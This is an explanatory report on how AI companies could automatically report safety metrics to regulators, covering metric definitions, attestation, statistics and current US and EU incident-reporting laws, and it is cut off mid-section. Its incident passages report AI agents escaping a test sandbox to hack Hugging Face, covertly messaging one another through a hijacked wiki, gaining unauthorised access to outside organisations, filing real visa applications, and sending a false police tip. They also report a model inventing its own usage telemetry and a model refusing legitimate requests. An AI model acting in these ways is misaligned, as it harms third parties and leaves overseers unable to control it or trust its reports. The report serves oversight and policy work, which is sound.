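# Automated Reporting of AI Safety and Reliability Metrics to Regulators

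## What automated safety reporting is and where trust can fail

In automated safety reporting, a company's computer systems send a government regulator measurements of how safely and reliably its products work, on a fixed schedule and without anyone compiling a report by hand. Power stations have reported their emissions in roughly this way for decades. AI companies could do something similar, because they already test their models before release and continuously collect data on errors, outages and safeguards afterwards. As of December 2026, though, no complete system of this kind is known to operate for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Other industries have working parts of such a system, and there are a few AI prototypes and many proposals.

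The proposals mostly respond to a timing problem. A company tests a model, declares it compliant and releases it, and then people use it in ways nobody tested. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) uses the term "compliance fiction" for the assumption that a system that passed once still passes later, and notes that an unchanged model can start breaking the rules because its users ask for different things. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly criticizes the European Union's AI Act for relying largely on pre-market reports and periodic updates afterwards.

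A steady flow of numbers would help with the timing but do much less for trust, because the metrics would be self-reported. Each company would produce and submit the numbers that describe it.

### One number, from the model to the regulator

Take the weekly share of harmful requests that a deployed model refuses. This is a safety metric, a number meant to show how safe or reliable an AI system is, and the arithmetic is trivial:

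refusal share = harmful requests refused ÷ all harmful requests received

The denominator is the exposure, the number of chances the model had to fail. Without it, a regulator can't tell whether refusing 40,000 harmful requests in a week is a good result or a terrible one.

The chain starts with measurement. At the scale of a popular chatbot, software has to identify which requests were harmful and which replies were refusals. For its GPT-5 model, OpenAI used other language models to check whether each reply broke the company's content policy. That was a model evaluation, a defined test of a model's abilities or behaviour that yields a score. The weekly refusal share would need similar grading on live traffic.

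The next step is to record telemetry, which is data that a running system collects about itself and sends elsewhere. It has three forms. Logs record events, such as a content filter blocking a reply. Traces follow one request through all its steps, such as splitting a question into two web searches and combining the results into an answer. Metrics are numbers tracked over time. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for telemetry, now has conventions for generative AI that cover model inputs, response details and the amount of text processed. For the refusal share, the useful record is a log entry with the time, the type of violation and what the system did about it.

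Then a program does the calculation, and small choices matter. Suppose a safeguard fails completely for three hours one night, and the model refuses 97% of harmful requests during the rest of the week. If requests arrive evenly, the weekly figure falls only to about 95%. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter on running its large online services, describes a similar problem, in which a system that handles 200 requests in every even-numbered second and none in the odd ones has the same average load as one that handles a constant 100 per second. Google recommends standard definitions that fix the averaging period, which requests count, and where the measurement happens.

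The company's system then sends the result to a regulator dashboard, the regulator's system for receiving, checking, displaying and comparing reported metrics. Ideally, the result follows a schema, a fixed machine-readable definition of the fields, units and allowed values. OpenAI has two public pages that look a little like a regulator dashboard, but OpenAI chooses what goes on them. Its Safety Evaluations Hub is meant to share safety metrics on an ongoing basis as well as at launch, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. Its *Deployment safety* page carried new safety documents through autumn 2026.

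The last step is the decision, for which engineers have useful terms. A service-level indicator is a measured property of a running service, such as the share of requests answered correctly and on time. A service-level objective is the target for that indicator over a stated period. Google's engineers measure the indicator, compare it with the objective, then work out and make the changes needed to close any gap. To check whether a target has consequences, they ask what happens when somebody misses it. A regulator that set a 97% objective for refusals would also have to decide what happens when somebody misses it.

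Evaluation scores and live metrics can differ enormously for the same model even when no one has made a mistake. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document that accompanies the model, OpenAI reported results on test conversations built around cases its existing models handled badly, and warned that the error rates did not represent average traffic. A regulator who put those scores on the same chart as a live refusal share would mistake the difference for a collapse in the model's performance.

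### Three things people mean by "attest"

Proposals for trustworthy reporting often have the company "attest" to its numbers. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists several separate meanings for *attestation*, three of which matter here.

An executive attests by signing a statement. Under the U.S. Code's *Corporate responsibility for financial reports*, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company certify that they have reviewed each annual or quarterly report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission. This makes a named person accountable, but the certification covers only what that person knows, and a chief executive is unlikely to know that a grading model has been misreading requests in Portuguese.

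An auditor attests by giving an independent opinion on somebody else's claim. Under *AT Section 101*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees US company audits, auditors should take the job only if the criteria for judging the claim are objective, measurable, complete and relevant. They should decline if the criteria are so vague that competent people would not get similar measurements. An AI safety metric based on "harmful requests" could easily fail that test. Passing it would not make different companies' metrics comparable. In the standard's own example, one firm may measure customer satisfaction by resolved complaints and another by repeat purchases. An auditor could approve both, and could also approve two AI companies' refusal rates that count quite different things.

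In hardware attestation, a machine's hardware signs a record of what software ran. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the internet standards body IETF, a machine (the Attester) produces evidence about itself, a Verifier checks that evidence against a policy, and a Relying Party uses the result to decide whether to trust the machine. For the refusal share, the company's server would be the Attester and the regulator the Relying Party. The regulator could then learn that the agreed counting program had run, but people would still have to judge whether the program counted the right thing.

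### Six ways the number can fail

A poor definition is the fault most likely to get past every other safeguard, because a figure can be useless even when everyone does their job honestly. For example, a model that refuses everything scores 100% on the refusal share. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that in cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also turned away more legitimate ones. This trade-off can be avoided, as OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had improved on both. A regulator who saw only the refusal share could not tell these cases apart.

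Even a refusal rate depends on what counts as a refusal and which requests are included. When safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, detect a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model, an older model answers instead. More than 95% of sessions involve no such fallback, according to the company's announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026) describes how outside testers had to decide how to count fallbacks. Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers in its scores. Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that treated every refusal as a failure, and found that the model declined nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, it declined about 35%. The three rates,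 under 5%, about 35% and nearly 100%, can all be correct because their denominators differ. On Agents' Last Exam, the switch to the older model appeared in a separate log event and not in the reply, so a program that looked for refusals only in replies would have missed it.

A metric's definition should also include the settings under which the model runs. OpenAI runs its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys, because most usage happens at those settings, and runs its capability tests at the highest. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where the company adds safety instructions, than through the API without them. The share of requests that Opus 5 refuses each week would therefore depend on the mix of website and API customers.

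A false reading happens when a metric is well defined but the instrument measures it wrongly. Dussert tested four small language models as compliance judges on 49 prompts and replies with known answers. On yes-or-no checklists, where random guessing would be right about half the time, they agreed with the reference labels between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time. Changing the order of the questions reduced agreement by up to 25 percentage points. The sample was tiny and the models were small enough to run on a laptop, so these results are weak evidence about the graders a frontier company would use. Larger models could also be biased towards related models. Dussert cites work by Xu and colleagues in which language models screening job applications favoured text from their own model family, and an AI company would naturally use one of its own models as the grader.

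Errors in the grader also tend to inflate the reported refusal rate. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 4,000 harmful requests arrive in a week. The classifier detects 3,000 of them and the model refuses 2,850 of those, so the dashboard shows a refusal rate of 95%. The classifier missed the other 1,000 because they were cleverly disguised, and the model refused only 400 of them. The true refusal rate is 3,250 out of 4,000, or about 81%.

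A simpler failure is an edited record. If someone deletes the log entries from a weekend when the system performed badly before the program counts them, the later calculations will be correct but based on altered data.

The calculation itself can be wrong or missing, usually without bad intent. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected a description of one result, the setting at which Fable 5 had done best on a test, and figures labeled with the wrong model's name. It listed the changes openly. If careful people make such mistakes in a major document, an automated feed will have them too, and may repeat them every week. Omissions are harder to spot. For example, a company might never compute the share of harmless requests that its model refuses.

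A selected result is a true number that the company picked because it looked good. For example, a company could calculate the refusal share for five products and report only the best one. Researchers make roughly this complaint about the usage reports that AI companies publish. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Anka Reuel of Stanford: "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

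Finally, people may fail to act on an accurate report. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a hazard may remain after it is detected unless the warning reaches somebody with the power to intervene, though automatic limits can stop some harm without a person noticing first.

Each fault needs its own remedy, and a signature helps with only some of them.

| Fault | Remedy | What a signature adds |
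|---|---|---|
| Poor definition | A public definition covering products, settings and denominator | Nothing, though an auditor may refuse to give an opinion on a vague one |
| False reading | People re-grade a random sample | Nothing |
| Edited record | A fingerprint of each record, lodged outside the company at once | Exposes edits made after signing |
| Wrong or omitted calculation | An outsider recalculates from the records | Hardware can show which program ran |
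| Selected result | A fixed list of what the company must report | An executive risks liability for omissions |
| Nobody acts | A threshold, a responsible official and legal power | Nothing |

### The case for using data that companies already have

The most direct argument for building on existing telemetry is *OpenAI's Telemetry* (2025), an essay in Asimov's Addendum, the newsletter of a research group that the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly co-founded. It gives four reasons for regulators to want this data. Telemetry reveals what a company is optimising for, since a firm that tracks conversation length may end up maximising it. It also shows whether the system is healthy, which safeguards operate in practice (not just which ones the company has promised) and how well they work, and what risks appear in real use. The essay suggests that companies could meet a monitoring commitment in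 the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by opening part of their telemetry through a secure, restricted connection.

In *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand*, O'Reilly (2023) uses the history of bookkeeping to argue that AI regulators should begin with the measurements companies already use to manage their systems. Medieval merchants invented bookkeeping to run their own businesses, and regulators later made it compulsory and uniform. By August 2025, the AI Disclosures Project's plans included using company telemetry for confidential outside audits (*Year One*).

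This argument is good, but it has a weak spot. Companies report metrics honestly internally largely because the people reading them want to know the answer. Once the same metrics go to a regulator, the company has a reason to care how they look, so honest internal reporting is a poor guide to what the company will show the regulator.

Engineers have begun work on the technical side. *Traccia* (2026) proposes turning OpenTelemetry data into compliance evidence that a machine can check while the system runs. Dussert's prototype scores each reply against several legal criteria, combines the scores by weight, and excludes any model that falls below the minimum on even one criterion. It is designed to refer strong disagreements between its automated judges to a human. Both tools are for the company operating the AI, and neither provides a working feed to a regulator.

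The telemetry essay also describes a small experiment in which its author asked OpenAI's o3 model for the telemetry that the company held on the author's own usage. After several attempts, the model produced a detailed and plausible profile. The author then exported the conversation logs and counted independently. The model had reported 24 active days, but the logs showed 29, with 495 messages. Most of the other statistics also differed, and the author concluded that the model probably had no access to the telemetry and had made up at least some of the answer.

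This case covers one user and one model, and the export held raw logs, so it cannot show what OpenAI's internal metrics were. It still supports the practical rule that a model's description of its own telemetry is not evidence, and that a regulator has to take the data from the logging system. The rule also applies to parts of the essay. Its sample traces and figures, such as 99.97% uptime, came from Claude, so they illustrate what telemetry looks like but are not actual records.

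### The main objections

Cost is the most obvious objection to automated reporting and probably the weakest, at least for large companies that already collect the data. But *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warns that some developers may lack the resources to collect and document what a regulator wants, and that agencies may be unable to protect or analyse what they receive. It also warns that some companies may test less rigorously if the law forces them to disclose safety test results.

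Secrecy is a harder problem because companies worry about trade secrets and legal liability, and users have reason to worry about governments reading their conversations. In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) take the privacy concern seriously but note that Britain's statistics office continuously receives anonymised payment data from credit card providers. A weekly refusal share reveals even less because it is a single percentage. Privacy is harder to protect when someone checks that figure, because re-grading a sample means reading what users typed.

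The strongest objection to automated reporting is that it can create false confidence in whatever is easy to count. Google's engineers warn that teams who start from what they can easily measure end up with less useful targets, even for web services, where the right answer is usually clear. Counting a model's refusals is easy, but it is harder to measure whether the model is slowly making its users worse at their jobs. O'Reilly cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's point that harms to society as a whole need a longer view and broader measurement than companies typically attempt. Stein and Dunlop find that most companies hold data on how people use their systems but lack assessments of the effects, so there is no telemetry to send regulators about some of the most important harms.

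## What AI companies report to governments today

AI companies in the United States and Europe mostly report to governments after something has gone badly wrong, and they write these reports in prose. As of December 2026, two laws bind developers of frontier models there: California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and the EU's AI Act. New York and Illinois have passed laws much like California's that take effect on January 1, 2027.

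### California, New York and Illinois

California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These "frontier developers" must tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

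The incident report is short. It gives the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. Developers file it through a web portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and members of the public can use the same portal.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They do this every three months unless they write to the office to set another reasonable schedule. They must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, which they can do in a system card. The law lets each company decide which measurements, if any, to include in a summary.

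A large developer that fails to report, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or doesn't follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but doesn't risk this fine.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, explains the thinking behind SB 53. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The report treats several practical questions as open, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should triage incident information. So far, company disclosure is much better developed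 than public verification. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a model or collect a company's logs.

New York's Governor signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Under the Act, developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, which can be before it is certain. This early start matters because companies like to finish investigating before they report. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government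 that one of its agents had breached a government statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurer, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised for not sharing its preliminary findings sooner.

Illinois will also allow companies 72 hours to report an incident. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, requires them to send incident reports to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Most of the Act takes effect in January 2027, and the requirements for a safety framework and an annual outside audit follow in 2028.

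The Illinois law requires large developers to provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports "in a machine-readable format to facilitate verification of model claims." Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three state laws and lists this format rule only for Illinois. The rule covers what a company publishes when it releases a model, but not the incident reports or quarterly summaries. The Act also does not define "machine-readable" or specify a schema, so two companies could comply with files that no single program could compare.

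### The European Union

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that the EU AI Act's safety duties apply to any company that has used at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. Article 55 of the Act requires these companies to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days.

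The deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a detailed, voluntary guide to compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta has not, and must show compliance by other means. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. These reports are much more detailed than California's, covering the chain of events, the root cause, corrective measures and any patterns the company found in its monitoring after release.

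The European Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on grounds including supplying incomplete information.

The AI Office began enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, start in December 2027 and August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Unlike California's office, the AI Office can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, and order corrective measures. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement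 Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". The unit with these powers had 36 people when enforcement began (The Next Web, *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*), so it may have little choice but to start informally.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
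| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit 2028 | Code August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Training threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 2 to 15 days for signatories |
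| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and Attorney General | AI Office |
| Repeat reports | Internal-use risk summaries, every three months | Same | Same | Updates every four weeks on an open incident |
| Form | Web portal, written statement | Written statement | Written statement; machine-readable summaries at release | Commission template |
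| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Since 2023, China has required generative AI providers to tell the authorities about unlawful content and users who misuse the service. The Future of Life Institute, which surveyed company practices in late 2025, points out that these rules concern control of information and are not directly linked to catastrophic or frontier risks.

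### What Washington has asked for

The US federal government has demanded incident reports, but Fischer and Presta, writing at the end of November 2026, found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report when an AI agent breaks out of its limits.

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete US visa applications in May and August, which it had also reported to the government. Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the practice version failed to load and the model found the real one on a State Department website. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force created in October, then announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair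 any harm. At its first formal meeting, the task force gave Emil Michael, a senior defence official, the job of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

The next day, NIST published voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). These are more precise than the task force's demand. They define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if no one outside the company is affected. The definition excludes cases where an agent misbehaves mainly because an attacker planted instructions for it. A near miss is an event that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

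The agencies also recommend that companies preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what an agent did. A company that did this would already have much of the raw material for automated reporting. However, these steps are voluntary, as is sharing reports with the three agencies.

Companies may still feel they have to comply. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the Trump administration as regularly blocking releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. A company that wants to release its next model on time has a good reason to answer the task force's calls. But this pressure does not set a common format, a deadline more exact than "immediately", or a stated penalty.

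### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation. It is unclear whether the company had to tell any government, even though the hack seems like the sort of event incident reporting is for.

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the other from loss of control. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The agent's conduct is of a kind the definition covers, since the definition includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models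 that evade their developer's control, but the damage was far below either threshold.

In the fourth kind of incident, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Only this definition could cover an incident without casualties or enormous losses, and a lawyer might try to argue that a sandbox escape fits. California officials concluded that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the mandatory reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara of the AI governance think tank GovAI. New York and Illinois use essentially the same four definitions, so the incident probably would not have triggered their 72-hour reporting deadlines either.

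OpenAI notified the EU, but its duty to do so is disputed. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The break-in arguably caused none of these. Fischer and Presta point out that the Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding. Article 55 also applies only once a company has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the break-in was an internal research model it had never released.

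The AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Euronews reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Anthropic's case involved a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On December 6, more than four months after that break-in, the Commission, the regulator with the strongest powers, was still assessing the replies, and formal probes could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

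According to GovAI, current rules do not reliably lead companies to report such incidents, outsiders to investigate them, or other developers to learn from them. The public found out about recent cases from independent researchers, government evaluators, the victims, or the companies' own announcements. The brief recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would remove both obstacles to reporting the Hugging Face case, which caused no casualties and involved an unreleased model.

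GovAI also recommends rules that specify which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent that took it. These two recommendations would matter even more for automated reporting, because without them an investigator, or a program counting incidents, may have no record to work from. The brief also calls for independent investigation of serious cases, trials of safe harbours for candid early reports, and follow-up to check that companies have fixed what failed and shared the lessons.

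Near misses are far more common than disasters, which makes them useful for statistics, but someone has to decide which events count, a problem GovAI's list does not solve. A company that defines "near miss" broadly would look more dangerous than one that defines it narrowly, even if its models behaved better.

### When the company doesn't notice

Every deadline above depends on the developer having discovered the incident or having reason to suspect it. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident in September and filed a report with the Commission, which would not disclose when the report arrived. Nobody has shown measurable harm, so it isn't clear which of the Code's deadlines applied, if any.

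Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. One of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected this in late September and told the department in early October, so nearly all of the delay came before any legal reporting period could have begun.

The wiki posts are probably the best practical argument for continuous data over incident reports. They averaged about 300 a day, and a routine count of messages from test systems to outside websites might have shown something strange within the first week. But that would have worked only if someone had thought to count those messages. The weekly share of refused requests would have looked normal throughout.

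### What companies publish by choice

Companies publish more numbers than the law requires. OpenAI aims to update its Safety Evaluations Hub on an ongoing basis, without committing to a particular interval. According to the Future of Life Institute, the platform security section of Anthropic's Transparency Hub in late 2025 included the number of accounts the company had banned, appeals it had processed, reports of child sexual abuse material it had sent to the US clearinghouse for such reports, and requests it had received from law enforcement.

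These figures are counts without an exposure, so a doubling of banned accounts could mean more misuse, more users or a better detector.

The companies' reports on malicious use give a fair idea of how often they disclose information voluntarily. The Institute lists eight from OpenAI between February 2024 and October 2025, published one to four months apart, and two from Anthropic, in March and August 2025. These reports describe cases the company chose to write up, such as influence campaigns it had disrupted, and do not track a fixed set of measurements. Meta published quarterly integrity reports on its social platforms, but the Institute found none about its frontier AI models. Nobody outside the companies can enforce these schedules, so a company could delay publication after a bad quarter.

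### A proposal for quarterly numbers

ARI's blueprint comes closer to regular metric reporting than any of the laws. It would apply to developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file confidential reports with the federal government every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change. ARI modeled this on the quarterly and event-driven filings that listed companies make to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

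The filings would cover only the automation of AI research and development. ARI singles it out because AI systems that do more of the research could speed up every other risk and leave people less able to supervise the work. The companies also hold most of the evidence and have reasons to keep it private.

The blueprint's most useful idea is to rank measurements by how easily an outsider could check them. Each filing would be based on auditable measures, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work in each category of research. Company estimates, such as how many hours of a human researcher's work its AI replaced, could only supplement these. Computing figures are easier to check because an examiner can compare them with records of what ran on the company's machines, while a company can dispute what counts as a researcher-hour. The examiner would still need a rule for what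 counts as "autonomous", and ARI leaves such measurement rules to later regulation.

Developers would also report what share of the AI's autonomous work a person had examined. Suppose (again with invented figures) that people review 1,000 of the 5,000 code changes that AI agents make in one quarter, and 1,200 of 24,000 in the next. Reviewers have done more work, but the share has fallen from 20% to 5%, which a regulator could not see from a count of reviews alone. The share doesn't measure whether reviewers understood what they approved, so ARI pairs it with a test of meaningful oversight. Among other things, the test covers whether people can intervene before others build on the AI's work, and whether the volume and speed of that work leave time for a real assessment.

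Under the proposal, companies would face penalties for knowingly making false statements and for failing to keep the required records, but not for a truthful disclosure in itself. The government would publish aggregate findings, and companies would publish summaries covering only safety, evaluation and oversight. Congress has not enacted the proposal. If it did, the regulator would learn a good deal about how AI companies do research but would not get regular figures on how released models behave toward users.

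### The distance to an automated feed

In a year with no reportable incident and no new model, a large developer on the standard schedule would send California four written summaries. Reporting a weekly refusal share would instead produce 52 figures for every model, each with its denominator. No rule now in force requires companies to send a government that figure or any other running measurement of a deployed model, or to connect their telemetry to a regulator's computers. ARI's filings would add auditable numbers, but only quarterly and on a single subject. The Illinois format rule would make companies' summaries machine-readable from 2027, but companies will publish them when they release a model, before most of the telemetry about its use exists.

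## Defining a metric so that its value means something

A law that required companies to report a running measurement would have to define it precisely enough that two companies whose models behave alike would report the same number. The definition of a rate has to specify the event counted, the exposure, the model version and its settings, the population of requests, the grader, the time window and the uncertainty.

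The table gives two invented examples. One is a model evaluation that measures how often attacks succeed, where an attack is a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards. The other is a service-level indicator for a chatbot.

| Part | Attack success rate (model evaluation) | Answered-request share (service-level indicator) |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A reply that gives usable help with a task on a published list of prohibited tasks | A complete reply within 30 seconds, with no server error |
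| Exposure | 2,000 different attacks, each tried once | Every valid request that reaches the company's outer servers, including any it turns away when overloaded |
| Model and settings | The exact version on sale, with customers' default settings and safeguards | Each version on sale, reported separately |
| Population | A random draw from a sealed pool, with fixed shares for each language and subject | All customers, with website and API traffic reported separately and the company's own tests left out |
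| Grader | A named grading model, plus two people who re-grade 200 random replies | Timers and error codes on the outer servers |
| Time window | Within seven days of each new version's release | 30 days, starting at midnight UTC |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval and the grader's measured error rate | No sampling error, since the count covers every request, but the company states any gaps in its logs |

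Most of these entries block a way for a company to report a better number without improving its system. A company that left out the requests it turned away could report a perfect answer rate while half its customers saw an error. A tight cap on reply length could cut off harmful answers before they became useful, making the system look safer in the test than it is for customers with a looser cap. The company would also have to report every run, because otherwise it could repeat the evaluation and report only the best result.

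Published AI results rarely come with this much detail. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) checked 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric for the few settings an outsider would need to rerun the test. At least one setting was missing from 96.5% of them. The cap on reply length was missing from 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, was missing from 93.9%. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the database held results from both the developer and an outsider. The outsiders' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' included none.

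Different organizations also often get different scores for what looks like the same test. In 94 of 181 groups of results from more than one organization, scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. That threshold does not account for sampling error, so chance may explain some of the gaps, and the database may lack details that companies published elsewhere. But a regulator with only these entries could not tell which score to believe.

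### How much a sample can tell a regulator

Suppose that 60 of the 2,000 attacks succeed, a rate of 3%. A different draw of 2,000 attacks from the same pool would give a slightly different rate. The usual approximation for a 95% interval, where p is the measured rate and n the number of trials, is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here the square root is about 0.0038 and the margin is 0.75 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 2.25% to 3.75%. If the next version of the model scored 3.5%, a regulator should not conclude that it had got worse, because chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

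When a test finds no failures, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. A better approach is to find the highest true failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures. For 3,000 trials, solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a rate of about 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. A model that resisted all 3,000 attacks could therefore fail once in every 1,000, and at that rate a service that received a million such attacks a week would have about 1,000 failures a week.

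Both calculations assume that the trials are independent, and in AI testing they often aren't. If the 2,000 attacks were 200 prompts tried ten times each, and each prompt either always worked or never did, the test would contain only 200 independent results. The interval would widen to between 0.6% and 5.4%. This is why the definition above requires the attacks to be different from one another.

The interval also doesn't account for the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses some successful attacks, running more attacks only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

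### Availability, and why it isn't safety

Reliability targets require less statistical analysis, but the choice of measurement window and exposure still matters. A 99.9% availability objective allows 43.2 minutes of downtime over 30 days. Over a year, it allows almost nine hours, which a company could use up in a single day.

Availability measured in minutes can also differ from availability measured in requests. If the 43.2 minutes of downtime come when traffic is five times its average, the service fails to answer about 0.5% of the month's requests, so it misses a 99.9% objective measured in requests even though it meets the same objective measured in minutes.

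Neither version measures whether the answers are safe. If a chatbot receives a million requests and answers 999,500 of them on time, its availability is 99.95%. It would still be 99.95% if 2,000 of the answered requests were for help with a crime and the model helped with all of them.

Safety and availability can even move in opposite directions. When the filter that checks for harmful replies crashes, a company can hold back all replies until the filter recovers, which lowers availability, or let them through unchecked. A regulator that set only an availability target would reward the company for letting them through.

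### An outage defined in law

EU open-banking law already includes a reliability metric. Banks must let authorised payment and budgeting apps reach customers' accounts, usually through a dedicated interface. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389, this interface must be as available as the bank's own online banking, and the bank must publish quarterly statistics on both. Under Article 33, the interface may be presumed down when five requests in a row go unanswered for 30 seconds. Under European Banking Authority guidelines, downtime starts at the first of those five requests and is totalled in seconds for each day from midnight to midnight.

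The presumption lets an app developer use its own logs to show that an outage happened, without the bank admitting anything. But an interface that answered every fifth request and ignored the other four would never trigger it. Although the EU is replacing the directive behind these rules, the Commission's 2023 proposal for the new regulation kept the five-request test.

AI services could adopt a similar rule for outages now. A safety rule would be much harder to write, because the provider and the regulator can both tell that a request went unanswered, but they may disagree about whether an answer was dangerous.

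### Counting the failures of self-driving cars

US regulators have faced this harder problem with self-driving cars for more than a decade, and their two main datasets are poor guides to which company is safest.

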